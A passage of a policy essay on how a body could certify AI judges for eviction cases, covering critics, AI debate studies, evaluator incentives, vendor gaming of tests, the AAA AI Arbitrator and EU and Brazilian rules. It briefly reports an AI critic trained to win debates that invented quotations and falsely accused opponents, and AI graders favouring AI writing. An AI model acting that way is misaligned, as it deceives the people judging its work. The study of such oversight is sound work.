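| Supervised tests that the certifying body runs | Run large tests and see the totals | Disguise a rehearsal as a test for bias |
| Public access to retired versions only | Run any test, but too late for past litigants | Find faults that the current version still has |

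Supervised tests look like the best compromise. A group would submit its plan, and the body would run the test and report how often each type of tenant won, without releasing individual rulings. That would reveal a bias without showing a landlord which wording works. The body would refuse plans that resemble a pending case. It could give the vendor a fixed time to correct a fault, but the group must be free to publish afterwards. Otherwise, the body could suppress embarrassing results.

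Litigants will still learn about the AI judge from its rulings, and a landlord that files 2,000 cases a year will have 2,000 of them to study. Suttle notes that courts may want open-weight models because they can download and run them privately, but litigants can do the same and test their arguments on a closely related model. Critics should therefore look for exploitable wording before the AI starts judging cases.

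### Accuracy or only doubt

Critics could make evaluators better at recognising bad opinions, or make them distrust every opinion. The closest evidence comes from experiments on debate as a way to supervise AI, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text under discussion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text. Critics may therefore help most when they draw on parts of the file that the evaluators haven't read.

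In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It fell from 51% to 49% among people who questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers. The debate clearly helped, although guessing would have got 50% right.

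A single adviser can also do harm. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people about COVID-19. When the adviser contradicted what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 63% to 59%, and from 66% to 53% among those who started with mainstream scientific views. Debate produced more accurate answers than the adviser did. A critic who attacked only one opinion in a pair would be much like that single adviser.

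But debate doesn't protect people from rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (exploiting people's tendency to rely on what they hear first). On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI model, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Even so, a certifying body should limit the length of objections and require plain language.

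Elasky and colleagues came closest to showing whether a critic makes judges more accurate or just more doubtful, although their judges were AI models checking solutions to coding and logic problems. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic lowered the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often it rejected correct ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and it didn't help. The judge also checked the solutions less often once it had the critic's view. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

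A certifying body could therefore ask for one short written critique of each opinion, with a page number or citation for every objection. Evaluators should check these references instead of trusting the critic. They should also answer the persuasion questions before they see the critique. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure, but the false ones were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Confidence is an unreliable guide, though, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

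The evaluators would then answer the same questions again, still without discussing the case. Carro and colleagues found that combining people's votes, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, and that discussion after the debate added nothing.

The county's pairs of human opinions with a known legal error can show what the critics are doing. The results might look like this:

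| Opinions | Persuade evaluators before the critique | Afterwards, if critics only add doubt | Afterwards, if critics improve accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally correct | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Legally wrong | 50% | 30% | 25% |

The county has only six such pairs, too few to tell these patterns apart reliably, so it should try out its critics on a larger set before the test.

### Attacking both opinions equally

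Critics who work harder on the AI's opinions than on the human judges' will make the AI look worse relative to the judges than it is. Suppose the AI and the judges each make a serious error in 20% of their opinions. If the critics find three-quarters of the AI's errors but only a quarter of the judges', the AI will appear to err in 15% of its opinions and the judges in 5%.

The same critic should therefore attack both opinions in a pair, spend equal time on each and not know who wrote them. Critics can work from the versions the evaluators read, in which a clerk has already replaced invented citations with a neutral mark.

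Each critic should argue for whichever side lost, even if that means attacking two opposite results in the same case. If a tenants' lawyer attacks every opinion for a landlord and a landlords' lawyer attacks every opinion for a tenant, the comparison can be unfair. When the landlords' lawyer is the better critic and the AI finds for tenants more often than the judges do, a larger share of the AI's opinions than of the judges' will face the tougher critic.

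Critics can't test human judges with the same attacks they use on the AI judge itself, because no human can decide thousands of versions of a file. A fault found this way shows that the AI has a weakness, but not that it is worse than a human judge. The body should therefore report these results separately from the win rate.

### AI as a critic, but not as a grader

AI could compare hundreds of opinions with full court files at little cost, but there are good reasons not to give it a vote. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave each AI-written judgment 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, while the examiners gave none. Its marks for language were much closer to theirs, so it was least reliable on the legal content, which matters most in a judicial opinion.

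An AI grader may also prefer AI writing. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people experienced in writing AI research papers to compare anonymous scientific literature reviews. AI-written reviews won only 23% of their decisive comparisons with human-written ones, and the experts' votes ranked the human-written reviews first among ten sources. When the AI model Qwen3 graded 500 of the comparisons, the human-written reviews ranked eighth. Qwen3 agreed with another AI grader on the overall winner about 75% of the time, but with the experts only about 61%. Agreement between AI graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

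Giving Qwen3 examples based on the experts' writing and judgments raised the correlation between its ranking and theirs from 0.47 to 0.79. A certifying body could do the same, but it would first need many expert votes on judicial opinions, and a vendor could train its AI to score well with the improved grader.

Findings about literature reviews may not apply to judicial opinions, and newer models may grade better. But if an AI grader is biased, its votes will bias the win rate. An AI critic's objection is easier to check than a vote. If the objection is that the opinion overlooked a text message on page 14, someone can check that page, and a false objection wastes only a few minutes.

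An AI critic that favours AI writing could criticise human-written opinions more often than AI-written ones. The certifying body can test for this by planting the same errors in both kinds of opinion and counting how many the critic finds in each. The body should also use critics based on models from several developers, and none from the vendor.

### Paying critics and counting the faults they find

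The certifying body, not the vendor, should appoint the critics from a separate pool. Their pay shouldn't depend on whether the AI passes or on how many evaluators they persuade. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI critic trained to win arguments often invented quotations or falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question, and it easily swayed the AI judge. Human critics have reputations to protect, but a reward for winning would still tempt them to exaggerate.

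A better arrangement is an hourly fee, plus a bonus for each fault that an outside lawyer confirms without knowing who wrote the opinion. Critics would lose a smaller amount for each objection that the lawyer rejects. If the bonus is b and the penalty is c, raising an objection pays on average only if the chance of confirmation is above:

c / (b + c)

With a bonus of $200 and a penalty of $50, that chance is 20%. Without a penalty, critics would gain by objecting to everything, and a very high penalty would discourage them from raising serious but uncertain problems. The bonus and penalty must be the same for human and AI opinions.

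Evaluators would see the confirmed faults before they answer again. No one can confirm objections about the meaning of the law in the same way, so the body should present those as argument. The second answers would decide the result, and the pass mark would stay the same. Deducting points for the faults as well would count them twice.

Grave errors would also count towards the separate cap, which is harder to meet when critics are looking for them. The county fails an AI that makes more than two grave errors in 120 cases. An AI that makes one in 2% of its cases would stay within the cap about 88% of the time if evaluators noticed only half of the errors, but about 57% of the time if critics found them all. The county should account for this difference when it sets the cap.

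If a tenant's race or sex affects the AI judge's rulings, the body should withhold the certificate until the vendor has corrected the problem, however high the win rate. Volokh would ask only that the AI be at least as fair as human judges. A stricter rule is reasonable because the vendor can change the AI before it hears a case, and an uncorrected prejudice could affect every tenant in the county.

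The body should also set a maximum for how often the order of the arguments may change the ruling. A court could reduce the harm by having the AI decide every case twice, once with each side going first, and sending the case to a human judge if the rulings differ. The steadiest models changed their ruling in 11% of hard appeals. Even at that rate, a court with 20,000 cases a year would send about 2,200 to human judges.

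## Keeping vendors from steering the evaluators

Nobody wants the AI judge to pass more than its vendor does, and nobody knows more about its weaknesses. A vendor can exploit both facts without bribing anyone. It could:

- choose the evaluators or pay them itself, so that they hope it will hire them again;
- offer them consulting work or a job after the test;
- limit what testers can see, or give them a better version than litigants will get;
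- withdraw before the certifying body publishes a bad result;
- test many private versions and report only the best one;
- obtain the evaluators' past grades and tune the AI to their tastes.

Software companies openly do several of these things when developing ordinary products, often for good reasons. These practices become a problem when a company presents the results as independent evidence.

### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

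The best evidence on how payment affects evaluators comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the old system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one:

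- Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a step known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

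Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes all at once, nobody knows how much each one contributed. A certifying body that copied the random assignment and the central pool but left out the back-checks might get much less of the benefit.

### Back-checks without a pollution reading

The county's eviction test already draws its panel at random, and a payment pool is easy to add. An evaluator who works 130 hours at $200 an hour earns $26,000, so the seven legal evaluators would cost $182,000. The vendor would pay that into the pool before the draw and get nothing back if the AI failed. A flat charge this large could keep out a small non-profit. If it did, the body might charge large vendors more and use the surplus to help small ones.

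Back-checks are harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat could check a reading by putting a second instrument on the same chimney, but when two evaluators disagree about whether a landlord behaved reasonably, either could be right.

The body can still back-check the parts of an evaluator's work that have right answers, such as whether she noticed that the statute gives the tenant fourteen days, not ten. The pairs with a known legal error test this for the panel as a whole, and an outside lawyer can confirm any grave error from the file. To check the rest, a second panel could regrade 30 of the pairs without seeing the first panel's answers. A gap of up to about 14 points between the panels could be chance if evaluators' choices are as correlated as the county assumed in its planning. But if the first panel preferred the AI in 60% of its judgments on those pairs and the second in only 40%,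 something probably went wrong.

Evaluators shouldn't earn more for agreeing with the second panel. Auditors in Gujarat could earn their bonus by measuring carefully, but evaluators would earn theirs by guessing what most lawyers think. An evaluator who was the only one to notice a real mistake would have a financial reason to keep quiet about it.

A certifying body has one advantage over Gujarat's regulator because it can blind its evaluators. Gujarat's auditors knew which reading would please the client, but a blinded evaluator who wants to please the vendor must first work out which opinion the AI wrote. The bunching of the auditors' readings just below the limit also suggests a check that can be done without knowing the right answers. If far more AIs narrowly passed than narrowly failed over fifty tests, someone should look into how those evaluators graded.

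### The American Arbitration Association as developer, tester and seller

The AI Arbitrator is the nearest existing product to an AI judge, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has been involved in nearly every stage of it. The AAA doesn't offer it as an independent decision-maker, so it doesn't need the kind of certificate discussed here, but its history shows how one organisation can come to build, test and sell the same system.

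The AI analyses each key issue before it drafts an award, and the human arbitrator can comment on those analyses. The parties see the AI's summaries, but the AAA says they do not see the analyses or the draft.

The American Arbitration Association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 of the association's construction awards, according to its *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The system runs on OpenAI's models. Lawyers and other specialists from the association annotated more than a thousand past cases, and McKinsey describes the resulting dataset as a basis for both evaluating and improving the tool. Using the same dataset for both is efficient, but the test scores mean little unless the developers set some cases aside for testing.

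Lawyers and arbitrators from the AAA's construction panel gave feedback throughout. One of them, Pipkin, describes the experience in *From Skeptic to Steward*, an article on the association's website. During 2025 he and other construction lawyers tested the system's outputs and the logic of each step, and the developers worked their comments into the product week after week. He writes that the developers' care turned his scepticism into trust. The AAA now lists him among the arbitrators who handle its AI cases.

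Good software needs testers like Pipkin, and there is no reason to doubt his sincerity. But he would be a poor choice to certify the system, because he helped design it and would be grading his own suggestions. Panel members also get cases through the American Arbitration Association, which tells them in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that faster cases could mean more work for them.

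The published results are mostly about time and money. The AAA advertises decisions 20% to 25% faster and cost savings of 35% to 45%. It has also projected 30 to 45 days for a case that usually takes 60 to 75, or 40% to 50% less time. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not yet produced its first award as of March 2026, so the early figures must have come from trials and projections. A law firm's briefing, Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), put off assessing the awards' quality until more reliable data appeared.

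The association did make one claim about quality, telling Feiner in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human arbitrator. If true, that is a good result and close to what Volokh's test looks for, but its value depends on how the AAA measured it. An arbitrator who starts from the AI's draft may accept a result she wouldn't have reached alone, whereas two arbitrators who decide the same file separately have no draft to influence them. A fair comparison would therefore have everyone decide separately.

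An outsider has also tested the system. On the American Arbitration Association's podcast in December 2025, Bridget McCormack, then the association's chief executive, said it would release a white paper by John Choi, a law professor to whom it had given inside access. Such a study is much stronger evidence if the academic picks the cases and can publish a bad result without the developer's permission.

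The AAA has a commercial interest in good results. Frank Rossi, who defended the product on the same podcast, is the AAA's chief operating officer and chief revenue officer. Akin Gump reports that a vice president oversees the system's development and deployment, and Rossi says the same vice president runs its outreach and business development. McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* mentions a goal of ten times the current caseload capacity.

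### How far the association's safeguards go

Rossi answers that the AAA is a non-profit that has been trusted for almost a century and isn't doing this mainly for money. That deserves some weight, because a non-profit has no shareholders demanding a quick return, and the AAA would damage its main business if people stopped taking its awards seriously. But it still needs revenue, and its staff can be as proud of their product as anyone at a start-up.

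The opt-in rule is a stronger safeguard. Both parties must agree to use the AI, so either can insist on traditional arbitration, though Rossi says that takes more time and money. A tenant in a public court probably wouldn't have that choice.

A human arbitrator also signs every award and is accountable for it. The American Arbitration Association calls this role central to the system in *The AAA AI Arbitrator*. An internal committee oversees the AI, and in May 2026 the association appointed its first vice president for legal AI governance (American Arbitration Association, 2026).

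The signature gives more protection the more carefully arbitrators read the drafts. A supporter writing in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* acknowledged the worry that arbitrators would simply approve the drafts, but hoped they would be extra vigilant instead. The writer also admitted not knowing whether AI could yet decide any kind of arbitration, and wanted proof that it gets the right result before courts adopt it.

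The AAA could supply some of that proof by publishing how often arbitrators change who wins, and how often they change the amount by more than, say, 10%. The parties can't work this out themselves because they never see the drafts. The figures would matter even more if the AAA dropped the human review, and Rossi expects that some parties may eventually agree to accept the AI's decision without it.

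### Jobs after the test

The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that McCormack would step down on 2 October to work on AI for courts and judges. On 21 September, Clio, a legal AI company, announced that she would become general manager of its judiciary business. She leads Clio's commercial strategy for courts and dispute-resolution organisations, according to Legal Futures' *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026). LawNext's *Bridget McCormack, the Former Jurist Who Led Innovation* (2026) noted that her departure came two weeks after Clio revealed its plans for the judicial market.

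Nothing suggests that this move was improper. Both organisations announced it publicly, and McCormack had been running a developer, not a body that certifies other companies' products. But few people understand both courts and AI, so vendors will want to hire the same people a certifying body needs. What should happen if the head of such a body, or one of its evaluators, takes a job like this?

The prospect of a job with a vendor can influence an evaluator long before anyone offers one, because an ambitious lawyer will think of the possibility without anyone mentioning it. A 10% chance of a $300,000 position is worth $30,000 on average, more than the county's evaluators earn from the whole test.

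The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which someone who has judged a company may not work for it. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the previous year. The auditor can still change jobs, but the company then has to find a new accounting firm. A certifying body could similarly suspend the certificate of any vendor that hires an evaluator too soon, until a new panel has repeated the test.

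How long someone should wait before working for a vendor depends on their role. Two years seems reasonable for an evaluator, since a job offer that far away is worth much less. Staff who know the held-out cases or the names in the evaluator pool should wait until the body has replaced both. Longer bans would deter good candidates, especially mid-career lawyers, and leave the work to people near retirement. The body could offer higher pay to compensate, which would cost less than an unreliable certificate.

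### Testing 27 versions and showing one

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, much as blinded evaluators would compare opinions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could privately test many versions there and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before launching its Llama 4 models. When the researchers entered two identical copies of their own model, the scores differed by 17 points, so a developer with enough entries can expect an inflated score by luck alone.

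The site's operators disputed parts of this, arguing that new votes correct a lucky score once a model is public. A certification test has no later votes to make that correction, because the panel's work ends with its verdict.

Each private entry gives the vendor another chance at a false pass, just as a retake does. If a vendor entered 27 versions that all deserved to fail, and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 75% of the time.

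The scores will also look good. In a test with a margin of error of 10 points, the best of ten AIs that each have a true win rate of 45% will score about 53% on average. The versions can also differ in how they decide cases. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus disagreed about who should win 11 of 99 consumer disputes. A vendor with a dozen versions could pick whichever one agreed most often with the panel.

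The version that passes evaluation may also differ from the one the vendor sells. Meta's experimental model, tuned for conversation, ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

### What a vendor could do with old grades

A vendor that saw grades from an earlier test would learn what evaluators like. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Chatbot Arena, and its win rate on a set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it did no better on a standard test of general knowledge. The Arena's operators objected that those questions were not the Arena itself, but the experiment still shows that a model can move far towards one group's preferences without improving its general knowledge.

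The county's test would produce 840 comparisons by legal evaluators, enough to train a program that makes rough predictions of what such people prefer. Here is how a vendor might use one. Its AI writes two drafts for each case, either of which would beat the human opinion 45% of the time. Both would win in about 20% of cases, and exactly one would win in about 50%. If the program picks the better draft in 70% of those, the AI's win rate becomes:

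0.2025 + 0.495 × 0.7 ≈ 55%

This assumes that the two drafts succeed or fail independently, which favors the vendor because both drafts concern the same case. With ten drafts instead of two, even a weaker program could be useful.

Some of that gain might be real, since a draft that persuades one group of judges may well persuade others. But the program could also learn the habits of a particular panel, such as being swayed by long quotations from statutes. Drawing a new panel at random for each test limits this, but evaluators from the same state will share many habits.

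The vendor needs to know what went wrong and outsiders need to check the scoring, but secrecy makes both harder. The body can immediately tell the vendor how the AI did on each type of case and which faults an outside lawyer confirmed. It can release the individual grades, without evaluators' names, after it has retired the cases and replaced most of the pool.

### Access, withdrawal and the right to publish

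A vendor that controls access can avoid a test or dispute its results. When Stanford researchers examined legal research tools in 2024, Thomson Reuters turned down their requests to use the AI research tool in Westlaw, its main legal database, so they tested another of its products instead. Feiner reports that the company objected that this product wasn't built for researching primary law. It gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool only after they had published their first results.

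Legal AI benchmarks that depend on vendors' goodwill have to offer vendors attractive terms. For its first legal AI report, in February 2025, the testing company Vals AI let vendors choose which of seven tasks to enter. LexisNexis took part and then withdrew its product before publication. A vendor may withdraw for an innocent reason, such as having already replaced the version tested, but readers can't tell whether it withdrew for such a reason or because of a bad score. If 20 undeserving AIs take a test that wrongly passes 5% of such AIs, one will pass on average. If the other 19 withdraw, the public will see only the one that passed.

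Some vendors go further and use their licences to stop customers from publishing test results. Oracle's database licences have long barred customers from publishing performance tests without the company's permission. This kind of rule is called a DeWitt clause, after a professor whose tests had embarrassed Oracle.

A certifying body has more leverage than a benchmark if courts refuse to buy uncertified AI judges. It can also learn from AI developers' arrangements with safety testers in late 2026. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase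 of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms are much better than a right of veto, but a vendor with a right to redact can still withhold a lot. In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers got the conclusion but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. A developer may have good reasons to keep its research methods secret. Secrecy about the evaluation of an AI judge is harder to justify, because a tenant who loses her home under its ruling should be able to find out why anyone thought it fit to decide her case.

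Working closely with a vendor can also make evaluators too deferential. Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim what had gone wrong with its supervision, and people he interviewed told him that examiners had deferred too much to the banks. Someone has to work closely with the vendor to inspect its training records and confirm which version is under test, but that person shouldn't also grade opinions or talk to the people who do.

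### Terms for the contract

The certifying body should settle these points with the vendor before it draws the panel or the cases. The time limits are suggestions.

1. **Payment.** The vendor pays the full cost into the pool in advance and gets no refund if the AI fails. It pays no evaluator, critic or member of the body's staff directly.
2. **Contact.** The vendor deals with one named official, who keeps a record of every conversation and publishes it with the result. Any approach to an evaluator ends the test.
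3. **Later work.** For two years, the vendor and its main investors may not employ or pay anyone who graded or criticised the AI's opinions. A breach suspends the certificate until a new panel has repeated the test.
4. **One version.** The vendor hands over a fixed version, and the body records its digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the files. If the AI runs on another company's model, as the AI Arbitrator does, that company must agree to keep the model unchanged during the test.
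5. **Earlier attempts.** The vendor discloses every comparable test of the AI and its close variants, including private ones. It may enter one version a year, and each entry appears in a public register before the test begins.
6. **Access.** The body runs the AI on computers that it controls, with enough queries for the adversarial tests. The vendor can't see the test cases or step in while the AI is deciding them.
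7. **Grades.** The vendor receives totals for each type of case and a list of confirmed faults, without the full text of the held-out cases. If it obtains individual grades by any other route, it must report this and may not train on them.
8. **Withdrawal.** The vendor may withdraw freely until the body draws the cases. After that, the body publishes whatever results it has and records that the vendor pulled out.
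9. **Publication.** The vendor has 14 days to point out factual errors and ask for redactions, and the body publishes within 60 days of the final grades. An outside lawyer rules on any disputed redaction. Nobody may redact the win rates, the grave errors or the reasons for failing an AI, and if the body can't publish the evidence for a pass, it doesn't issue the certificate.
10. **Advertising.** Whenever the vendor mentions the certificate, it names the version, the court and the class of cases, and links to the full results.

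## Which body should appoint the evaluators and issue the certificate

A good contract stops the vendor from choosing its own evaluators and leaves that choice to the certifying body, which also decides who is eligible for the pool, sets the pass mark and rules on conflicts of interest. With these powers, a certifying body that wanted a particular result could get it more easily than any vendor.

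Six kinds of institution could plausibly do the job, and all of them may care how the test turns out:

| Candidate | What it knows | What it may want | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court system that will use the AI | The cases, the local law and how its judges work | A pass, to clear a backlog or justify money already spent, or a failure, to protect judges' posts | A higher court, usually in the same system |
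| A justice ministry | Court budgets and buying software | Cheaper courts, and judges who favour the state | The courts and the legislature |
| A general AI regulator | Testing software and inspecting vendors, but little about evictions | Credit for encouraging AI, or no blame for a scandal | The courts, including the one that wants the AI |
| An arbitral institution | Choosing and training arbitrators | Success for its own AI and failure for its rivals' | Parties who go elsewhere, and courts on narrow grounds |
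| A bar association | Law and daily court practice | Protection for lawyers' work, or faster courts for their clients | Its members, and in some places a supreme court |
| An independent institute | Whatever it can hire people to know | Enough tests to stay in business | Nobody, unless a statute provides for appeals |

### Courts and lawyers can want either result

Suppose a county court has 8,000 eviction cases waiting and has already spent $5 million building an AI judge. If the AI fails, the court's administrators will have to explain the $5 million. The court's human judges may hope it fails, so that they can keep their jobs. These opposing interests won't necessarily balance, because whichever group appoints the evaluators can act on its own preference.

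Either group could bias the pool of evaluators through eligibility rules, without recruiting known partisans. The administrators could require every evaluator to have completed the court's course on AI, which mostly attracts enthusiasts. The judges could require twenty years on the bench, which might favour people who think the job can only be done the way they have done it. Both rules sound reasonable, but even a fair, public random draw would then select from a pool that already leans one way.

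A small bias among the evaluators can change whether an AI passes. If the county's test, with 120 cases and seven legal evaluators, uses a 10-point margin, the AI has to show a true win rate above 40%. An AI that wins only 38% of comparisons would pass less than 1% of the time with unbiased evaluators, but about 32% of the time if they favoured it by five percentage points. An AI exactly as good as the judges would pass about 99% of the time with unbiased evaluators, but about 62% of the time if they leaned five points against it. These figures leave out each evaluator's own consistent tastes, which would make the results less predictable.

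A bar association also has a conflict of interest. Lawyers who charge by the hour may lose work to a faster court, while legal aid lawyers with too many clients may welcome one. The association's leaders answer to whichever group votes in its elections. But the association knows who practises housing law and who has a disciplinary record, so it should nominate lawyers for the pool without controlling who else gets in.

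An arbitral institution has more freedom in choosing its methods, because the parties agree to use it. It could reasonably certify an AI arbitrator for its own list if it told the parties that it had issued the certificate itself. But the American Arbitration Association already sells an AI system, so it would have a commercial interest in the result of any evaluation of a competitor's system.

An AI regulator or an independent institute has less at stake in a particular county's evictions. The regulator can hire lawyers to fill gaps in its knowledge of housing law. Its weakness is that governments often ask the same agency to both promote and police AI. An institute that depends on test fees has a reason not to fail too many products.

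### Ministries, and the courts' reply

A justice ministry that certifies AI judges is choosing judges. Many governments already help appoint human judges, but a human judge with a secure post can still rule against the government. An AI judge's certificate expires, so a ministry that disliked its rulings could decline to renew it and certify a product whose rulings it preferred. One such decision could replace the judge in thousands of cases at once.

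The state is also a frequent litigant. If a public housing agency brings 3,000 of the county's 20,000 eviction cases, a ministry would be certifying the judge that decides its own government's cases. Hasday's proposal for US immigration appeals has the same problem, because the attorney general would decide which seats go to AI judges and the federal government is a party to every case.

Courts can reasonably reply that judicial independence requires them to control their own tools. An outside agency that can withdraw a judge's software during a trial has power over that trial. Even a slow or unexplained approval process could discourage a court from using a tool that makes it harder for the government to win.

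That is a strong reason to let courts refuse an AI judge, but a weak reason to let them approve one alone. Judicial independence exists to protect litigants from pressure on the person deciding their case. It has never required judges to select their own colleagues, and in most countries others have at least some say in the choice. A court that refuses a certified AI also does so openly, and the legislature can ask why. If a court approves a bad AI after running its own test, outsiders may never learn that the AI is bad.

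### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI in the justice system in detail, but it leaves the assessment to the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. A court that builds its own system is the provider, so it assesses that system itself.

The Act imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it treats as high-risk. According to the text reproduced by SpringLex, these include helping courts to research and interpret the facts and the law and to apply the law to a particular case, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples, classes a system that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk. The system can't use the exemptions for minor tasks because its drafts are too close to the decision itself. Software that only transcribes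 hearings is not high-risk.

The legislators behind the EU AI Act had in mind AI that assists judges rather than replaces them. Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory text, states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide interpretation and don't create prohibitions by themselves, but anyone who proposed an AI judge in the EU would have to address this one.

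For some high-risk products, the provider must bring in a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to carry out assessments. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, a provider of justice AI instead follows a procedure called internal control, which requires no notified body. Under this procedure, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, and nobody independent has to read the opinions the AI writes.

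The Commission can later require outside assessment of justice AI, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies are available. That assessment wouldn't be a persuasion test either, because it centres on the same quality system and documentation. Assessors are also in short supply for now. The official list of specialisms for notified bodies has codes for three kinds of biometric system, such as emotion recognition, but none for justice.

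These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court that starts using a drafting tool in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without significantly changing its design before the requirements apply.

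National authorities still supervise the AI tools that courts use. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, but not those used in the administration of justice. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, each country gives the task to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions. The supervisor may not interfere with courts "when acting in their judicial capacity", a limit that reflects much of the courts' argument about independence. According to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the final list of supervisors may include judicial authorities, in which case some courts could supervise their own tools.

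Arbitration falls under the same rules when its outcomes have legal effects for the parties. *Clashing frameworks*, an article on the Act and arbitration, argues that these rules fit badly with confidentiality and the parties' freedom to design their own procedure, and it proposes exempting commercial arbitration wholly or in part. An exemption would remove little outside scrutiny of AI-written awards, since the Act doesn't require anyone independent to read them. But it could also remove the provider's other duties, including the documentation that a losing party might later want to see.

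### The Council of Europe and Brazil

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, considered certification earlier. In December 2020, its European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted a feasibility study on certifying AI tools for courts. Tools would have been assessed against CEPEJ's 2018 ethical charter, whose five principles cover fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and users' control over the tool. A tool could meet all five principles without writing convincing opinions.

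No working certification scheme appears to have followed. In 2023 CEPEJ instead produced an assessment tool that helps organisations check their own systems against the charter. This is useful to a court that wants to follow the charter, but it doesn't provide for independent readers to review the AI's opinions.

Brazil gave the job to the judiciary. Its National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes the resolution as a risk-based scheme similar to the EU's. It bans some uses, such as predicting from someone's personality whether they will reoffend, and requires safeguards for others. Brazilian courts are also building their own generative AI, partly because the country has more litigation than almost anywhere else.

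Ferrari is a federal judge and sat on the working group that the council set up to regulate generative AI in the courts. Judges like her know what a tool has to do in an overloaded court, and central control lets the council impose one set of rules on the whole judiciary. But central control also means that the same branch of government writes the rules, builds and uses the tools, and has the backlog of cases. The resolution doesn't appear to require anyone outside the courts to compare the AI's opinions with human ones.

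### Correcting mistakes afterwards

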